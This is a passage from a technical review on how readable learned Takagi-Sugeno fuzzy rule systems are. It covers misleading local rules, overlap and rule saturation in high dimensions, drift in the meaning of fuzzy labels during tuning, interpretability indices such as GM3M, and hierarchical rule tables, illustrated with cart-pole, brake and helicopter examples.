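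They illustrated the point with a simulated helicopter. They derived a linear formula for its behaviour at each airspeed from hover to 10 knots, in 1-knot steps, and blended the formulas. Then they calculated eigenvalues, which show whether a small disturbance dies out, grows or oscillates. When they interpolated the formulas' coefficients, the eigenvalues changed sensibly with airspeed. When they took the true slope of the whole blend, including the second sum, the eigenvalues no longer matched those of the individual formulas, even at the formulas' own airspeeds. They add that more formulas would not have helped, because closer spacing makes neighbouring formulas more alike but also makes the weights change faster, so the second sum need not shrink. Since a policy acts through its complete blended output, an auditor needs the eigenvalues calculated from the whole blend.

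Different rules can also produce the same behaviour. In the two-rule example, replacing the consequents with 4 + bx and 1 − b + bx gives an output of 4 − 3x for every value of b. With b = 10 the rules become "4 + 10x" and "−9 + 10x", and with b = −3 both become "4 − 3x". These rule bases look very different but describe the same controller, so a training algorithm that scores only the output gives them the same score.

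Shorten and colleagues found a case of this when they modelled the force of electrically stimulated rabbit muscle. They fitted six local formulas to 30 recordings of 590 samples each, and the combined model predicted the recordings very well. But the fourth formula had a positive eigenvalue, 7.14, so its output would grow without limit if it acted alone. They changed that eigenvalue to −1, which made the formula stable, and refitted its constant terms. The two versions were almost indistinguishable on the recordings. But a steady 37 Hz pulse train kept the fourth formula active for longer than the recordings had, and the original model's output drifted without limit while the modified model's did not.

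This case partly supports reading rules. Someone who examined the fourth formula would have noticed a fault that was not apparent from the model's accuracy on the recordings. But they could not have told from the formula's eigenvalue alone whether the fault would ever matter, because that depended on how long the formula stayed in control.

A local formula can mislead even when its slope is exactly right. Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith (2000), in *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models*, give an example from a simulated car. At one combination of speed and throttle, the correct local formula seems to imply that a driver who wants to slow down should open the throttle further. That reading is wrong because the formula's constant term outweighs anything the throttle can do. They found such problems mainly in states that a machine only passes through.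 Near a resting state the constant term almost vanishes, so the coefficients have to capture the behaviour. A robot in mid-stride is never near a resting state, so its local formulas can mislead in the same way.

### Making the rules match the behaviour

One remedy is to train each rule to fit the data in its own region as well as training the whole system. Yen, Wang and Gillespie (1998), in *A global-local learning algorithm for identifying Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy models*, proposed a method of this kind. A year later, in *Fuzzy Modeling with Local and Global Objectives*, Yen and Gillespie (1999) gave the reason plainly: a method that minimises only the overall error can produce a model whose individual rules are misleading. The local error adds up, over all states and rules,

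w_i (d − f_i)²

where d is the desired output. A rule therefore pays for its own errors in proportion to its weight. For the family of rule bases that all produce 4 − 3x, the local error averages (3 + b)²/6 over the range. That is 2.67 for the original pair, 28.2 for b = 10 and zero for b = −3, the only choice for which each rule on its own matches the controller.

In this example, the rules can be accurate locally without reducing overall accuracy, because the desired output is a straight line. When the desired output curves, a linear rule cannot match it across a whole region, so improving the local fit can worsen the overall fit. *On Multi-Objective Identification of Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Model Parameters* (Johansen and Babuška, 2002) treats this as a trade-off. For the simulated car, Johansen and colleagues fitted nine local formulas. Ordinary least squares gave poor slopes in the states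 that the car only passed through, but fitting each formula to its own region brought the slopes close to the true ones with no significant loss of overall accuracy. Constraints from prior knowledge also helped, such as requiring that opening the throttle never slows the car, as did test drives with larger and faster throttle movements.

A second remedy is to reduce the overlap, which tends to become excessive when an algorithm trains the fuzzy sets for accuracy alone. Zhou and Gan (2009), in *Extracting Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Rules with Interpretable Submodels via Regularization of Linguistic Modifiers*, tried the combined local and global training and found that some rules still behaved oddly. They attributed this to the fuzzy sets, which the training did not keep distinct. Their own method gives each set a parameter p that raises high degrees of membership and lowers low ones. As p grows,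 each set's core widens and its border with its neighbours narrows, until in the limit its edges are sharp. Sharper sets usually make the system less accurate overall, so the training balances sharpness against accuracy.

Zhou and Gan show that the second sum in the slope formula shrinks as p grows, so that a single rule dominates. This is true away from the borders between rules, but at a border the weight still shifts from one rule to the next, and a larger p makes the shift more abrupt. Suppose that in the two-rule example the whole shift takes place between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55. The controller's slope is +1 outside that band, as it is in both rules, but −39 inside it, where the output drops from 4.45 to 0.55. An auditor could then trust the rules in 90 per cent of the range, but would need to know where the borders lie.

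The third remedy is to use constant consequents, as the underwater robot does. *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems* (2023) also uses them in rules that set a spaceship's thrust in a version of the game Asteroids. Each rule then contributes a fixed output level, with no slope. With one input and triangular sets whose degrees add up to 1, the output equals a rule's constant exactly at the peak of its triangle and lies between the constants of the two nearest rules everywhere else. If the constants rise from left to right, so does the output. The disadvantage is that following a curve takes more steps than with linear formulas.

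The guarantee fails with bell-shaped sets. Suppose the rules are "if x is low, output 0" and "if x is high, output 10", with Gaussian curves centred on 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.3 respectively. The output is 0.04 at x = 0 and 6.2 at x = 1, but it falls back to 0.28 at x = 2. The narrow "high" curve falls off faster than the wide "low" one, so the "low" rule dominates again at large x. Won, Seo and colleagues (2001), in *Evolutionary computation based identification of a monotonic Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy system*, differentiated the output to find a condition on the parameters that guarantees a consistent direction. Kerk, Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Monotone Takagi-Sugeno-Kang Fuzzy Inference Systems with New Joint Sufficient Conditions*, did related work for complete grids. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a system that violates them may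 still have a consistent direction, so Teh, Tay and Lim developed a direct test for systems with one input, Gaussian sets and constant consequents.

### How many rules share a decision

A rule that fires to degree 0.001 counts as active but hardly affects the command, so a count of active rules can mislead. A better measure is the sum of the squared normalised firing strengths,

C = Σ w_i²

C is 1 if one rule has all the weight and 1/R if R rules share it equally, so 1/C is an effective number of rules. In the cart-pole state worked through at the start, the weights are 0.21, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.21, so C is 0.34 and the effective number of rules is about three.

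In a complete grid, the effective number of rules, 1/C, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input has two fuzzy sets and every reading belongs to them to degrees 0.7 and 0.3, each input multiplies C by 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With Walker2d's 17 inputs, the effective number of rules behind each command is about 10,500.

Learned rule bases usually have far fewer rules than a grid, and with many inputs they tend toward the opposite extreme. Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, explained why. They studied systems in which each rule has its own Gaussian set on every input. The degree to which a reading x_d belongs to the set with centre m and standard deviation σ is exp(−(x_d − m)²/2σ²). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the firing strength of rule r is exp(Z_r), where

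Z_r = −Σ_d (x_d − m_r,d)² / 2σ_r,d²

The score Z_r is 0 when the state lies exactly at the rule's centre, and it becomes more negative with distance. Dividing by the total gives the normalised firing strength:

w_r = exp(Z_r) / Σ_i exp(Z_i)

This is the softmax function, which neural networks use to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax saturates, meaning the highest score gets nearly all the weight when the gaps between scores are large. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three rules, first with small scores and then with scores 100 times as large. The last column shows the concentration.

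| Scores | Weights | C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.5, −0.3 | 0.4018, 0.2693, 0.3289 | 0.34 |
| −10, −50, −30 | 1, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |

Adding inputs concentrates the weight on the closest rule, because every input adds a term to each rule's score. Suppose a state is 0.9 standard deviations from the centre of rule A on every input and 1.0 from the centre of rule B. With two inputs, rule A gets 1.2 times the weight of rule B. With 100 inputs, it gets about 13,000 times as much, although the two rules describe the state almost equally well.

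Cui and colleagues count a rule as fired if its normalised firing strength is above 10⁻⁴. They tested systems on random data with between 5 and 2,000 inputs. When the Gaussian curves started with a standard deviation of about 1, the number of fired rules fell rapidly as inputs were added, and beyond a certain point, adding rules to the system did not increase the number that fired. On a set of book reviews with 400 features, most of a system's 60 rules contributed almost nothing on average.

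Saturation makes a single command easy to trace, because the auditor needs only the winning rule. But that rule may match the state poorly. In the second row of the table, it matches only to degree exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and has full control because the others match even less. The borders between rules are also hard to find. If two rules have the same standard deviations, the border between them lies where a weighted sum of all the inputs crosses a threshold, and no linguistic label corresponds to that sum. Near such a border, a tiny change in the sensor readings can produce a very different command.

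### Averaging the scores

Cui and colleagues propose a simple fix, called HTSK (for "high-dimensional TSK"), which divides each score by the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this turns the scores in the second row of the table into those in the first, and the weights even out again. In the example with rules A and B, rule A now gets 1.1 times the weight of rule B, however many inputs there are. The change is equivalent to multiplying every standard deviation by the square root of the number of inputs, so every fuzzy set becomes much wider than its original curve.

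They compared the repair, HTSK, with other methods on 14 classification datasets that had between 10 and 4,955 features, using 30 rules and repeating each run ten times. HTSK averaged 87.8 per cent accuracy, against 84.7 per cent for the ordinary system with initial standard deviations of about 1. The gain was largest on a colon-cancer dataset with 2,000 features (94.7 against 84.7 per cent), though that dataset has only 62 samples. The two were practically equal on the dataset with 4,955 features. None of these tasks involved control, where abrupt switching would cause problems that classification accuracy does not measure.

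The repair leaves auditors with a different problem, because nearly every rule now fires. In the tests on random data, this happened for every high-dimensional input, and with 200 rules, all 200 fired. That count may overstate how many rules affect the decision, since the threshold for firing is only 10⁻⁴. If one of 200 rules had 90 per cent of the weight and the others split the rest, all 200 would count as fired, but the effective number of rules would be only 1.2. In high dimensions, however, distances tend to become similar, and averaged scores then give the rules nearly equal weights. The output is then close to the plain average of all the consequents, and the "if" parts of the rules make little difference unless the consequents differ greatly.

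So an auditor can have a policy in which one rule determines the command, which may jump at hidden borders, or a policy that changes smoothly but whose every rule is needed to explain a single command. LogTSK, which Cui and colleagues also tested, falls somewhere between. It makes each weight proportional to −1/Z_r, so only the ratios between scores matter. For both rows of the table it gives weights of 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22, or about two effective rules. Its accuracy of 87.5 per cent was similar to that of HTSK, but it too fired almost all the rules in most of the tests.

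### Attempts to get few rules and smooth control

Hostetter and Chi (2025), in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, address the dilemma by replacing softmax with α-entmax, a family of functions that includes softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so an auditor can never dismiss a rule completely. Sparsemax can give zero weights. It subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the remaining weights add up to 1. For scores of −0.2, −1.0 and −0.6, softmax gives weights of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. Sparsemax subtracts −0.9 and gives 0.7, 0 and 0.3, so the second rule drops out. The weights change continuously with the scores, so the command does not jump when a rule drops out.

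Hostetter and Chi suggest, as an illustration and not a measurement, that a policy with 2,056 rules might use only three at a time. They trained policies with 64 to 256 rules to play seven scenarios of the video game DOOM, and an automated search chose between softmax and a setting between softmax and sparsemax, α = 1.5. The best policy used the sparser setting in three scenarios and softmax in four. In those three, it scored about as well as an ordinary neural network, which suggests that sparse weights need not reduce performance. But sparsemax also saturates if the scores are large enough. Multiplying the three scores above by five would give one rule all the weight. A sparse function therefore works best when something else keeps the scores small, such as averaging over inputs, but the search chose this combination in only one scenario.

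Another approach keeps overlap local through the shape of the fuzzy sets. A triangular set gives a degree of exactly zero outside its base, but its corners complicate training by gradient descent, which is one reason many learned systems use Gaussian curves. *SoftTri* (Sarani, Ardakanian and Mousavi, 2026) rounds off the corners while keeping the triangle's three parameters, and its curve approaches zero exponentially fast outside the base. In fitting a sine wave with five rules, it was about as accurate as Gaussian sets and clearly better than ordinary triangles. The tests covered functions of one and two variables and a small dataset on aerofoil noise. They used complete grids of rules, so the curve does not address rule explosion. The curve also dips slightly below zero just outside the base, where a rule pushes the output faintly in the opposite direction to its consequent. The dip reaches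 about −0.01 with the sharpness setting plotted in the paper and a triangle whose sides each span one unit.

Other designers discourage overlap or remove weak rules. *KANFIS* (2026) penalizes pairs of rules during training if they tend to fire on the same examples, and aims for rules with only two or three conditions. The penalty is zero only if no two rules ever fire together, and the system then switches between rules without interpolating. The strength of the penalty therefore determines how far the system moves from blending rules toward switching between them.

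*Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026) deletes any rule that accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total firing strength across the data. A rule's share of the total also depends on how often its conditions occur. If the firing strengths add up to 1 in every state, a rule that fires in only one state out of 200 but takes full control there, perhaps to handle an emergency, has a share of 0.5 per cent and would be deleted. With more than 100 rules, even a rule with an average share would fall below the threshold.

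## How tuning changes what the words in a rule mean

In the cart-pole controller, "leaning right" is defined by a straight line from −10° to +10° that a designer chose. A tuning algorithm changes such curves to reduce the controller's error, but usually leaves the words unchanged. A rule can therefore have the same wording after training but apply to different states.

Tuning leaves the words in a rule unchanged because most fuzzy systems store the rules separately from the curves that define their labels. The data base holds each label with the parameters of its curve, and the rule base refers to the curves only by label. *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2010) describes the usual procedure, which is to settle the rules first and then tune the data base. In a complete cart-pole rule base with four inputs and five sets per input,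 each set appears in 5³ = 125 of the 625 rules, so moving one set changes what 125 rules do without changing their wording.

### How the sets move

A brake controller might have two rules, "if the speed is low, brake with 0 N" and "if the speed is medium, brake with 10 N". The fuzzy sets "low" and "medium" are Gaussian curves centred on 1 and 2 m/s respectively, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s. At 1.4 m/s the controller brakes with about 3.5 N. Suppose the target force in the training data is 6 N at that speed.

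Gradient descent works out how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves each parameter in the direction that helps. For the centre m_i of rule i's set, the change is

−η (y − d) × (y_i − y)/F × f_i (x − m_i)/σ²

Here η is the step size, x the reading, y the controller's output, d the desired output, y_i the rule's consequent, f_i its firing strength and F the total firing strength. The formula does not depend on what a person would call a medium speed. With a step size of 0.01, "medium" moves from 2 to 1.79 m/s and "low" from 1 to 0.86 m/s.

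Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate systems, each written as a string of numbers (three per triangular set, for the peak and the two feet). It recombines and randomly alters the strings, favouring those with the smallest error. It doesn't need the slope of the error, so it can also change the numbers by large amounts.

Clustering builds the fuzzy sets from scratch. It makes one rule from each group of similar data points and uses the group's spread along each input as that rule's fuzzy set, so each rule has its own sets. *Building Fuzzy Graphs*, by Alcalá, Casillas and colleagues, compares such systems with ones that share labels across rules. In one of its tests, a system with shared labels used 10 fuzzy sets for 25 rules, while a system with separate sets for each rule used 147 for 49 rules. Someone could still label many of the 147 sets "medium", but the word would mean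 something slightly different in each rule.

### When "low" and "medium" merge

A simple measure of overlap is the greatest degree to which a single reading can belong to both of two sets A and B:

P(A, B) = max over x of min(A(x), B(x))

For two Gaussian curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance Δ apart, this maximum lies halfway between the centres, where the curves cross. The reading there is Δ/2 from each centre, so

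P = exp(−(Δ/2)²/2σ²) = exp(−Δ²/8σ²)

Suppose that after many training steps, the two speed sets have moved closer together and widened.

| | Δ (m/s) | σ (m/s) | Crossing height | Degree of "medium" at the centre of "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| After tuning | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Tuning raised the degree to which a typical low speed counts as medium from near zero to 0.80, so "low" and "medium" now mean almost the same thing.

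Tuning the sets also distorts the consequents. Suppose the brake should give 0 N at the centre of "low" and 10 N at the centre of "medium". With the original sets, this requires consequents of about −0.5 and 10.5 N. With the tuned sets, it requires about −40 and 50 N, because each rule must cancel most of the other's influence. The first rule now reads "if the speed is low, brake with −40 N", which means accelerating hard. The controller still produces reasonable forces between the two centres. But if "low" is now centred on 1.3 m/s and "medium" on 1.7 m/s, it brakes with about 36 N at 3 m/s, where the original would have used about 10 N. An auditor can still read a limit on the force from the consequents, but the range from −40 to 50 N is a poor guide to what the brake normally does.

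Published rule bases contain sets this close together. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* presents a clustered system that predicts how fast water passes through a membrane. Two of its sets for the pressure difference, in standardised units, have centres at 0.1 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so they cross at a height of 0.997. As printed, only four of the system's 18 rules are different, and one of them appears eight times. A reader could shorten the list to four rules but would have to record the number of copies of each, because eight copies carry eight times the weight of one when the system averages the rules.

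Some overlap does not show in the published curves, because HTSK in effect widens every set. With 100 inputs, two sets whose published curves cross at 0.46 behave as if they crossed at 0.99.

### What a set needs to deserve its label

Researchers have agreed on a list of conditions, known as semantic constraints, that the sets on one input should meet if people are to put words to them. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, define the main ones:

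- Coverage: every possible reading belongs to at least one set to a degree above zero. ε-completeness is a stricter version.
- Normality: every set has at least one reading that belongs to it fully.
- Distinguishability: every set has a clear meaning of its own and is easy to tell from the others on that input.
- Complementarity: the degrees of any reading add up to about 1.

Designers usually add a limit on the number of sets per input, often about seven, citing psychological work on short-term memory.

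Coverage and distinguishability conflict because sets wide enough to cover everything blur together, and narrowing them to keep them distinct leaves gaps. Triangular sets satisfy both requirements if each triangle's feet lie under its neighbours' peaks. The membership degrees then always add up to 1, and neighbouring sets cross at 0.5. Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic (2008), in *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares*, point out that the positions of the peaks completely define such a partition. An algorithm can therefore tune it only by moving the peaks.

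Even so, sliding can be enough to make the words lose their meaning. Neighbouring triangles still cross at 0.5 when the peaks of "low" and "medium" are only 0.01 m/s apart, so an auditor has to check where the peaks are as well as the crossing height.

The same 2011 review classifies measures of interpretability by whether they assess complexity or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rule base or the fuzzy sets.

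| | Rule base | Fuzzy sets |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of sets, number of inputs |
| Meaning | Consistency of rules, number of rules firing at once, cointension | Coverage, normality, distinguishability, complementarity, drift from the original sets |

(Cointension is how closely the model's relation between inputs and outputs matches that of the system it models.) Gacto and colleagues found that most of the work they reviewed used measures from the top row, and that there were no widely accepted measures for the bottom row. This matters to an auditor because the tuned brake, with two rules of one condition each, scores almost as well as possible on complexity even though its rules are badly misleading.

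Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) quote a definition of interpretability as the possibility of estimating a system's behaviour "by reading and understanding the rule base only". A tuned system rarely meets that standard, because the curves that tuning changes are stored in the data base rather than the rule base.

### Measuring how far a set has drifted

If the original sets matched what people mean by the words, it makes sense to measure how far tuning has moved them. The GM3M index, which Gacto and colleagues introduced in 2010, combines three comparisons between each tuned triangle and its original:

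GM3M = (δ × γ × ρ)^(1/3)

Suppose a triangle has its peak at b, its left foot at a and its right foot at c, and that tuning moves the peak to b′. The permitted range for b′ runs from halfway between a and b to halfway between b and c. If I is half the width of that range, then

δ = 1 − |b − b′|/I

The quantity γ compares shapes. Let r be the distance from the left foot to the peak divided by the distance from the peak to the right foot, and r′ the same ratio after tuning. Then

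γ = min(r, r′)/max(r, r′)

Finally, ρ is the smaller area divided by the larger. Each of the three measures takes the value of the worst set in the system, so many sets that stayed in place cannot offset a few that moved badly. Multiplying the measures has a similar effect, since one value near zero brings the whole index close to zero.

Suppose the cart-pole's "upright" set has its peak at 0° and its feet at −10° and +10°. The peak may move by up to 5° either way, and tuning moves it to 3° and the feet to −6° and 14°. Then δ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The left side is now 9° wide and the right side 11°, so γ = 9/11 = 0.82. The base is still 20° wide, so ρ = 1. If no other set has moved further, GM3M = (0.4 × 0.82 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.69.

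A score of 0.69 out of 1 sounds acceptable, but this controller treats a pole leaning 3° to the right as perfectly upright. An auditor would learn more from the three parts than from the index, and most from the shift in degrees. GM3M also takes the original sets on trust. It gives a perfect score to any partition that tuning has left alone, including one whose labels never made sense. Galende and colleagues extended the index to other curve shapes and to systems with private sets. (Whether scores like these match people's own judgements is a separate matter.)

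### What constraints cost in accuracy

An index like GM3M makes it possible to optimize meaning and accuracy together. Gacto and colleagues ran an evolutionary search with three goals: small error, few rules and high GM3M. Such a search returns a range of solutions, from the most accurate to the closest to the original sets, and the designer chooses among them. On nine prediction tasks with real data, Gacto and colleagues report solutions that were both easier to interpret and more accurate than those of comparable methods.

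Training by gradient descent usually takes much less computation, but it needs a single score to improve. The obvious way to build that score is to add a weighted penalty for indistinct sets to the error. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, found that this worked poorly. They trained 500 systems with different penalty weights on data from a power plant. None with an R² (the share of the variation that a model explains) of 0.8 or more got even halfway to the target for distinctness. A system trained for accuracy alone reached an R² of 0.94.

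Their own method, X-ANFIS, alternates between the two goals. In each round of training, it fits the consequents by least squares, adjusts the sets to reduce the error, and then shifts the centres of neighbouring sets towards a target distance of 0.5 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. They tested it on nine datasets with five rules per system. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | R², accuracy only | R², X-ANFIS |
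|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Daily bike rentals | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The median loss across all nine datasets was 0.01, and the loss exceeded 0.02 only on the airfoil noise dataset. The average distance between neighbouring sets, which had been between 0.08 and 0.16, rose to 0.50.

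That looks like a bargain, but the distance is not really a measure of overlap. For sets with centres m₁ and m₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂, it is

D = √((m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

so a difference in width counts as much as a difference in position. Two sets centred on 0.5, with widths of 0.1 and 0.6, have a D of 0.5 and meet the target exactly, although a reading of 0.5 belongs fully to both. This is more than a theoretical worry. Five centres between 0 and 1 have four gaps, which average at most 0.25. To reach an average D of 0.50, neighbouring sets must therefore also differ in width by at least 0.25 on average. The experiment shows that gradient training can meet a second target at little cost, but it does not show that "low" and "medium" ended up well apart.

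Khaled and colleagues also found that ordinary Gaussian sets failed to train on the power plant data when they started out narrow. With a starting width of 0.0625, R² was about −3.9, far worse than always predicting the average. Designers therefore tend to start with wide sets, which overlap before training begins. X-ANFIS instead uses Cauchy curves, 1/(1 + ((x − m)/γ)²), where γ is now the curve's width. These trained well from every starting width tested, but they have longer tails, so distant rules keep more influence. Three widths from its centre, a Cauchy curve still gives a degree of 0.1, against 0.01 for a Gaussian.

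The number of rules mattered too. When each rule has its own set on every input, 50 rules put 50 sets on each input. Khaled and colleagues found that these could not all be distinct without leaving gaps in coverage or losing their meaning. They conclude that the problem is the number of rules, not the number of inputs, since the superconductivity data had 81 inputs and caused no difficulty. This is true of the sets on any one input, but an auditor still has to read 405 conditions if there are five rules with 81 conditions each.

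The designers of the desalination system avoided the problem by not tuning the sets. They converted the raw measurements into three inputs that engineers in the field already use, and spaced "low", "medium" and "high" evenly on each. They fitted only the consequents. Choosing a better penalty on large coefficients cut the average percentage error from 32 to 7 per cent without moving a set. The clustered system's error was 8.2 per cent, and the two systems' average absolute errors were nearly equal, at 0.486 and 0.49 litres per square metre per hour. The designers acknowledge that moving the sets might have reduced the error further, but they rejected this because it would have shifted boundaries that experts had chosen.

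These fixed sets are very distinct, with a crossing height of exp(−2), or 0.14, but their coverage is thin. If all three inputs fall midway between sets, even the best-matching rules fire to a degree of only exp(−2)³, or about 0.0025. The study's scores for distinctness are less useful than its printed rules, because it reports a score of 2.610 for the clustered system on a measure it defines as 1/(1 + D), which cannot exceed 1.

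### When constraints improve accuracy

An older experiment suggests that constraints can even help. Destercke and colleagues started from a standard algorithm that places a Gaussian set on every distinct value in the data, makes a rule from every example, and keeps the rules that explain the most variation. They replaced the Gaussian sets with a few triangles per input whose degrees add up to 1. They compared the two versions on fuel consumption data for 392 cars, training on nine tenths of the cars and testing on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

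| | Original | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sets per input | 86.8 | 3.3 |
| Rules | 182.9 | 19.3 |
| Test error | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| Test error with at most 20 rules | 3.88 | 3.03 |

The original version had about one rule for every two cars it trained on, so it could fit noise in the data. Its rules also matched new cars poorly. When it was limited to 20 rules, at least one rule fired above 0.1 for only 40 per cent of the test cars, compared with all of them for the constrained version.

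Alcalá and colleagues found something similar when they estimated the length of power lines in Spanish villages from the population and the distance to the furthest customers. A genetic algorithm that could put each rule's sets anywhere had the lowest training error of all the methods but the highest test error, 365,692. A related algorithm that first kept each set close to an initial label had a test error of 166,579, about the same as a neural network (167,092). The best system with shared labels had a test error of 223,300. In this case, keeping sets near a familiar label helped accuracy, but giving each label the same meaning in every rule did not. Another unconstrained algorithm did fairly well, with a test error of 197,941, so the lack of constraints alone does not explain the first algorithm's high test error.

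Benchmark results from this period need careful interpretation. In *Comments on the Benchmarks*, Roubos and Babuška (2003) re-examined a popular test in which a model predicts experts' overall rating of rice from its flavour, appearance, taste, stickiness and toughness. A linear formula with five parameters was more accurate than most of the published fuzzy models, one of which had 243 parameters, and at least as easy to read. They argued that every fuzzy model should have to outperform a linear one. The constrained car model does, with a mean absolute error of 2.02 miles per gallon against 2.61 for linear regression. Khaled and colleagues give no linear comparison. Roubos and Babuška could not check the power-line problem because they did not have the data.

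All these experiments concern prediction from a fixed set of data. In a controller, a small average error could still matter a lot in the few states where the machine is close to failing.

### Can learned rules have meaningful words?

The machine learning researcher Hüllermeier argues in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) that fuzzy rules suit knowledge that an expert writes down, but lose most of their merits when an algorithm extracts them from data. In one of the paper's examples, a textile expert uses eight rules to describe how temperature, time and dye concentration affect the colour of polyester. The expert knows what "high temperature" means in those rules because the expert chose the words. With learned rules, people use a model they did not produce.

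Hüllermeier calls the interpretability of learned fuzzy models a "myth", for several reasons. Accurate models tend to need many rules, whose interactions are hard to follow. The positions of learned sets depend on a random sample and may reflect its outliers. The algorithm chooses these positions for accuracy, so the sets may not fit any word, let alone one that different users understand in the same way. Showing users the sets' curves overwhelms them with technical detail, but showing only words requires someone to find words that fit. Hüllermeier concludes that learned fuzzy models are no more interpretable than other kinds of model, and often less so.

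Many fuzzy-systems researchers would accept part of this. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar (2015), in *Interpretability of fuzzy systems*, say that using fuzzy sets is not enough to make a model interpretable. Researchers in the field usually respond by constraining the learning, and the car experiment is good evidence that this reduces redundant sets and excess rules.

Destercke and colleagues also describe a case in which reading learned rules helped people find suspect data. They built a rule base to warn of acid build-up in a wastewater reactor, using 589 samples that experts had scored for risk. Two of its 53 rules predicted a very high risk at a high pH, which makes no chemical sense because a high pH means the water is not acidic. Each rule rested on a single sample, and the team removed both samples as errors, possibly caused by a faulty sensor. They then retrained the system and cut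 the number of different rule conclusions from 49 to 6 so that each could have a verbal label. They put the resulting loss of accuracy at 15 per cent.

This answers Hüllermeier only in part. The readers could spot the bad rules because chemists share a fixed scale for pH and because they already knew in which direction the risk should change. Constraints guarantee that "low", "medium" and "high" are distinct and in the right order, but not that "high" begins where an engineer would say it does. Many inputs to a learned controller, such as the angular velocity of a robot's knee, have no agreed point at which "fast" begins.

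Hüllermeier accepts a mixed approach, in which an expert writes the rules and an algorithm fits the curves to data, and reports that it worked well for the dyeing problem. Drifting labels are most likely to mislead an auditor under this approach, because the rules are still in the expert's own words and a reader has good reason to trust them. Only comparing the curves before and after training would show that the words now mean something else.

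## Rules built on intermediate variables and learned features

A rule for a car might read "if the gap ahead is dangerous, brake hard". No sensor measures danger, so the controller must first calculate it from the distance, the speed and the state of the road. The rule then needs one condition instead of three. A hierarchical fuzzy system calculates such intermediate variables with smaller fuzzy systems, while some newer policies use a neural network. Both designs keep the rules short even when there are many inputs, but an auditor can understand a rule only if they know what its variables stand for.

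### Chains of small tables

Suppose a lunar lander has eight sensor readings, each with five fuzzy sets. A small rule table takes the first two readings and outputs a number, u₁. A second table takes u₁ and the third reading and outputs u₂. The chain continues until the seventh table takes u₆ and the eighth reading and outputs the command. If the intermediate variables also have five sets each, every table has 25 rules and the whole chain has 175, compared with 390,625 for a complete rule base over all eight readings.

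Each table after the first adds one reading, so n inputs need n − 1 tables and (n − 1)k² rules. The number of rules therefore grows linearly with the number of inputs instead of exponentially. Walker2d would need 400 rules for each motor. The tables can also be arranged like a knockout tournament. For eight readings, four tables take two readings each, two combine their outputs, and one produces the final result. This uses seven tables, the same number as a chain, but each reading passes through only three.

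The saving comes from a restriction on what the controller can do. Hüllermeier writes a hierarchy of this kind as

f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z))

The inputs y and z can affect the output only through the single number h. Suppose the first table in a cart-pole hierarchy calculates the force from the toy controller, 0.6θ + 0.08ω, and later tables adjust it for the cart's position and velocity. The first table gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 for a pole that leans 4° to the right and swings back at 30° per second, and it also gives 0 for a pole that is upright and still. The later tables therefore can't adjust the force differently for these two states, even if the cart is about to run off its track.

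### Intermediate variables with and without names

In that hierarchy, the first table's output has an obvious name, "the push that the pole needs". An auditor can check the first table alone by asking whether the push is in the direction the pole leans, and then read a later rule such as "if the pole needs a push to the right and the cart is near the right end, push lightly".

Now suppose an algorithm chose the pairs, and it paired the cart's position with the pole's angular velocity in one table and the cart's velocity with the pole's angle in another. A third table combines their outputs, u and v. One of its rules might be "if u is medium and v is high, push left". To find out when this rule applies, the auditor has to find every combination of position and angular velocity that makes u medium, and do the same for "v is high" with velocity and angle.

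If a_i rules in the first table lead to label i, and b_j rules in the second lead to label j, then a final rule about i and j expands into a_i × b_j rules about the sensors. Over the whole final table, this adds up to

(Σ a_i)(Σ b_j) = 25 × 25 = 625

which is the size of the complete cart-pole rule base. So the hierarchy saves the auditor work only if they can stop at u and v without expanding them.

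Magdalena (2019), in *Semantic interpretability in hierarchical fuzzy systems*, also argues that fewer rules make a hierarchy easier to interpret only if its intermediate variables are meaningful. Magdalena calls hierarchies that meet this condition "semantically decouplable", because a reader can understand each rule table on its own.

An older design avoids intermediate inputs. In *Hierarchical decomposition of fuzzy controllers based on meta-knowledge* (Magdalena, Monasterio-Huelin and Rivero, 1998), the output of one level changes the meaning of the words in the next. For example, an upper table could estimate how slippery the road is and lower the speed at which "fast" begins. The lower rules would still refer to measured speed. But labels such as "fast" would drift in meaning by design while the machine was running, so an auditor would have to know their current definitions before predicting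 any action.

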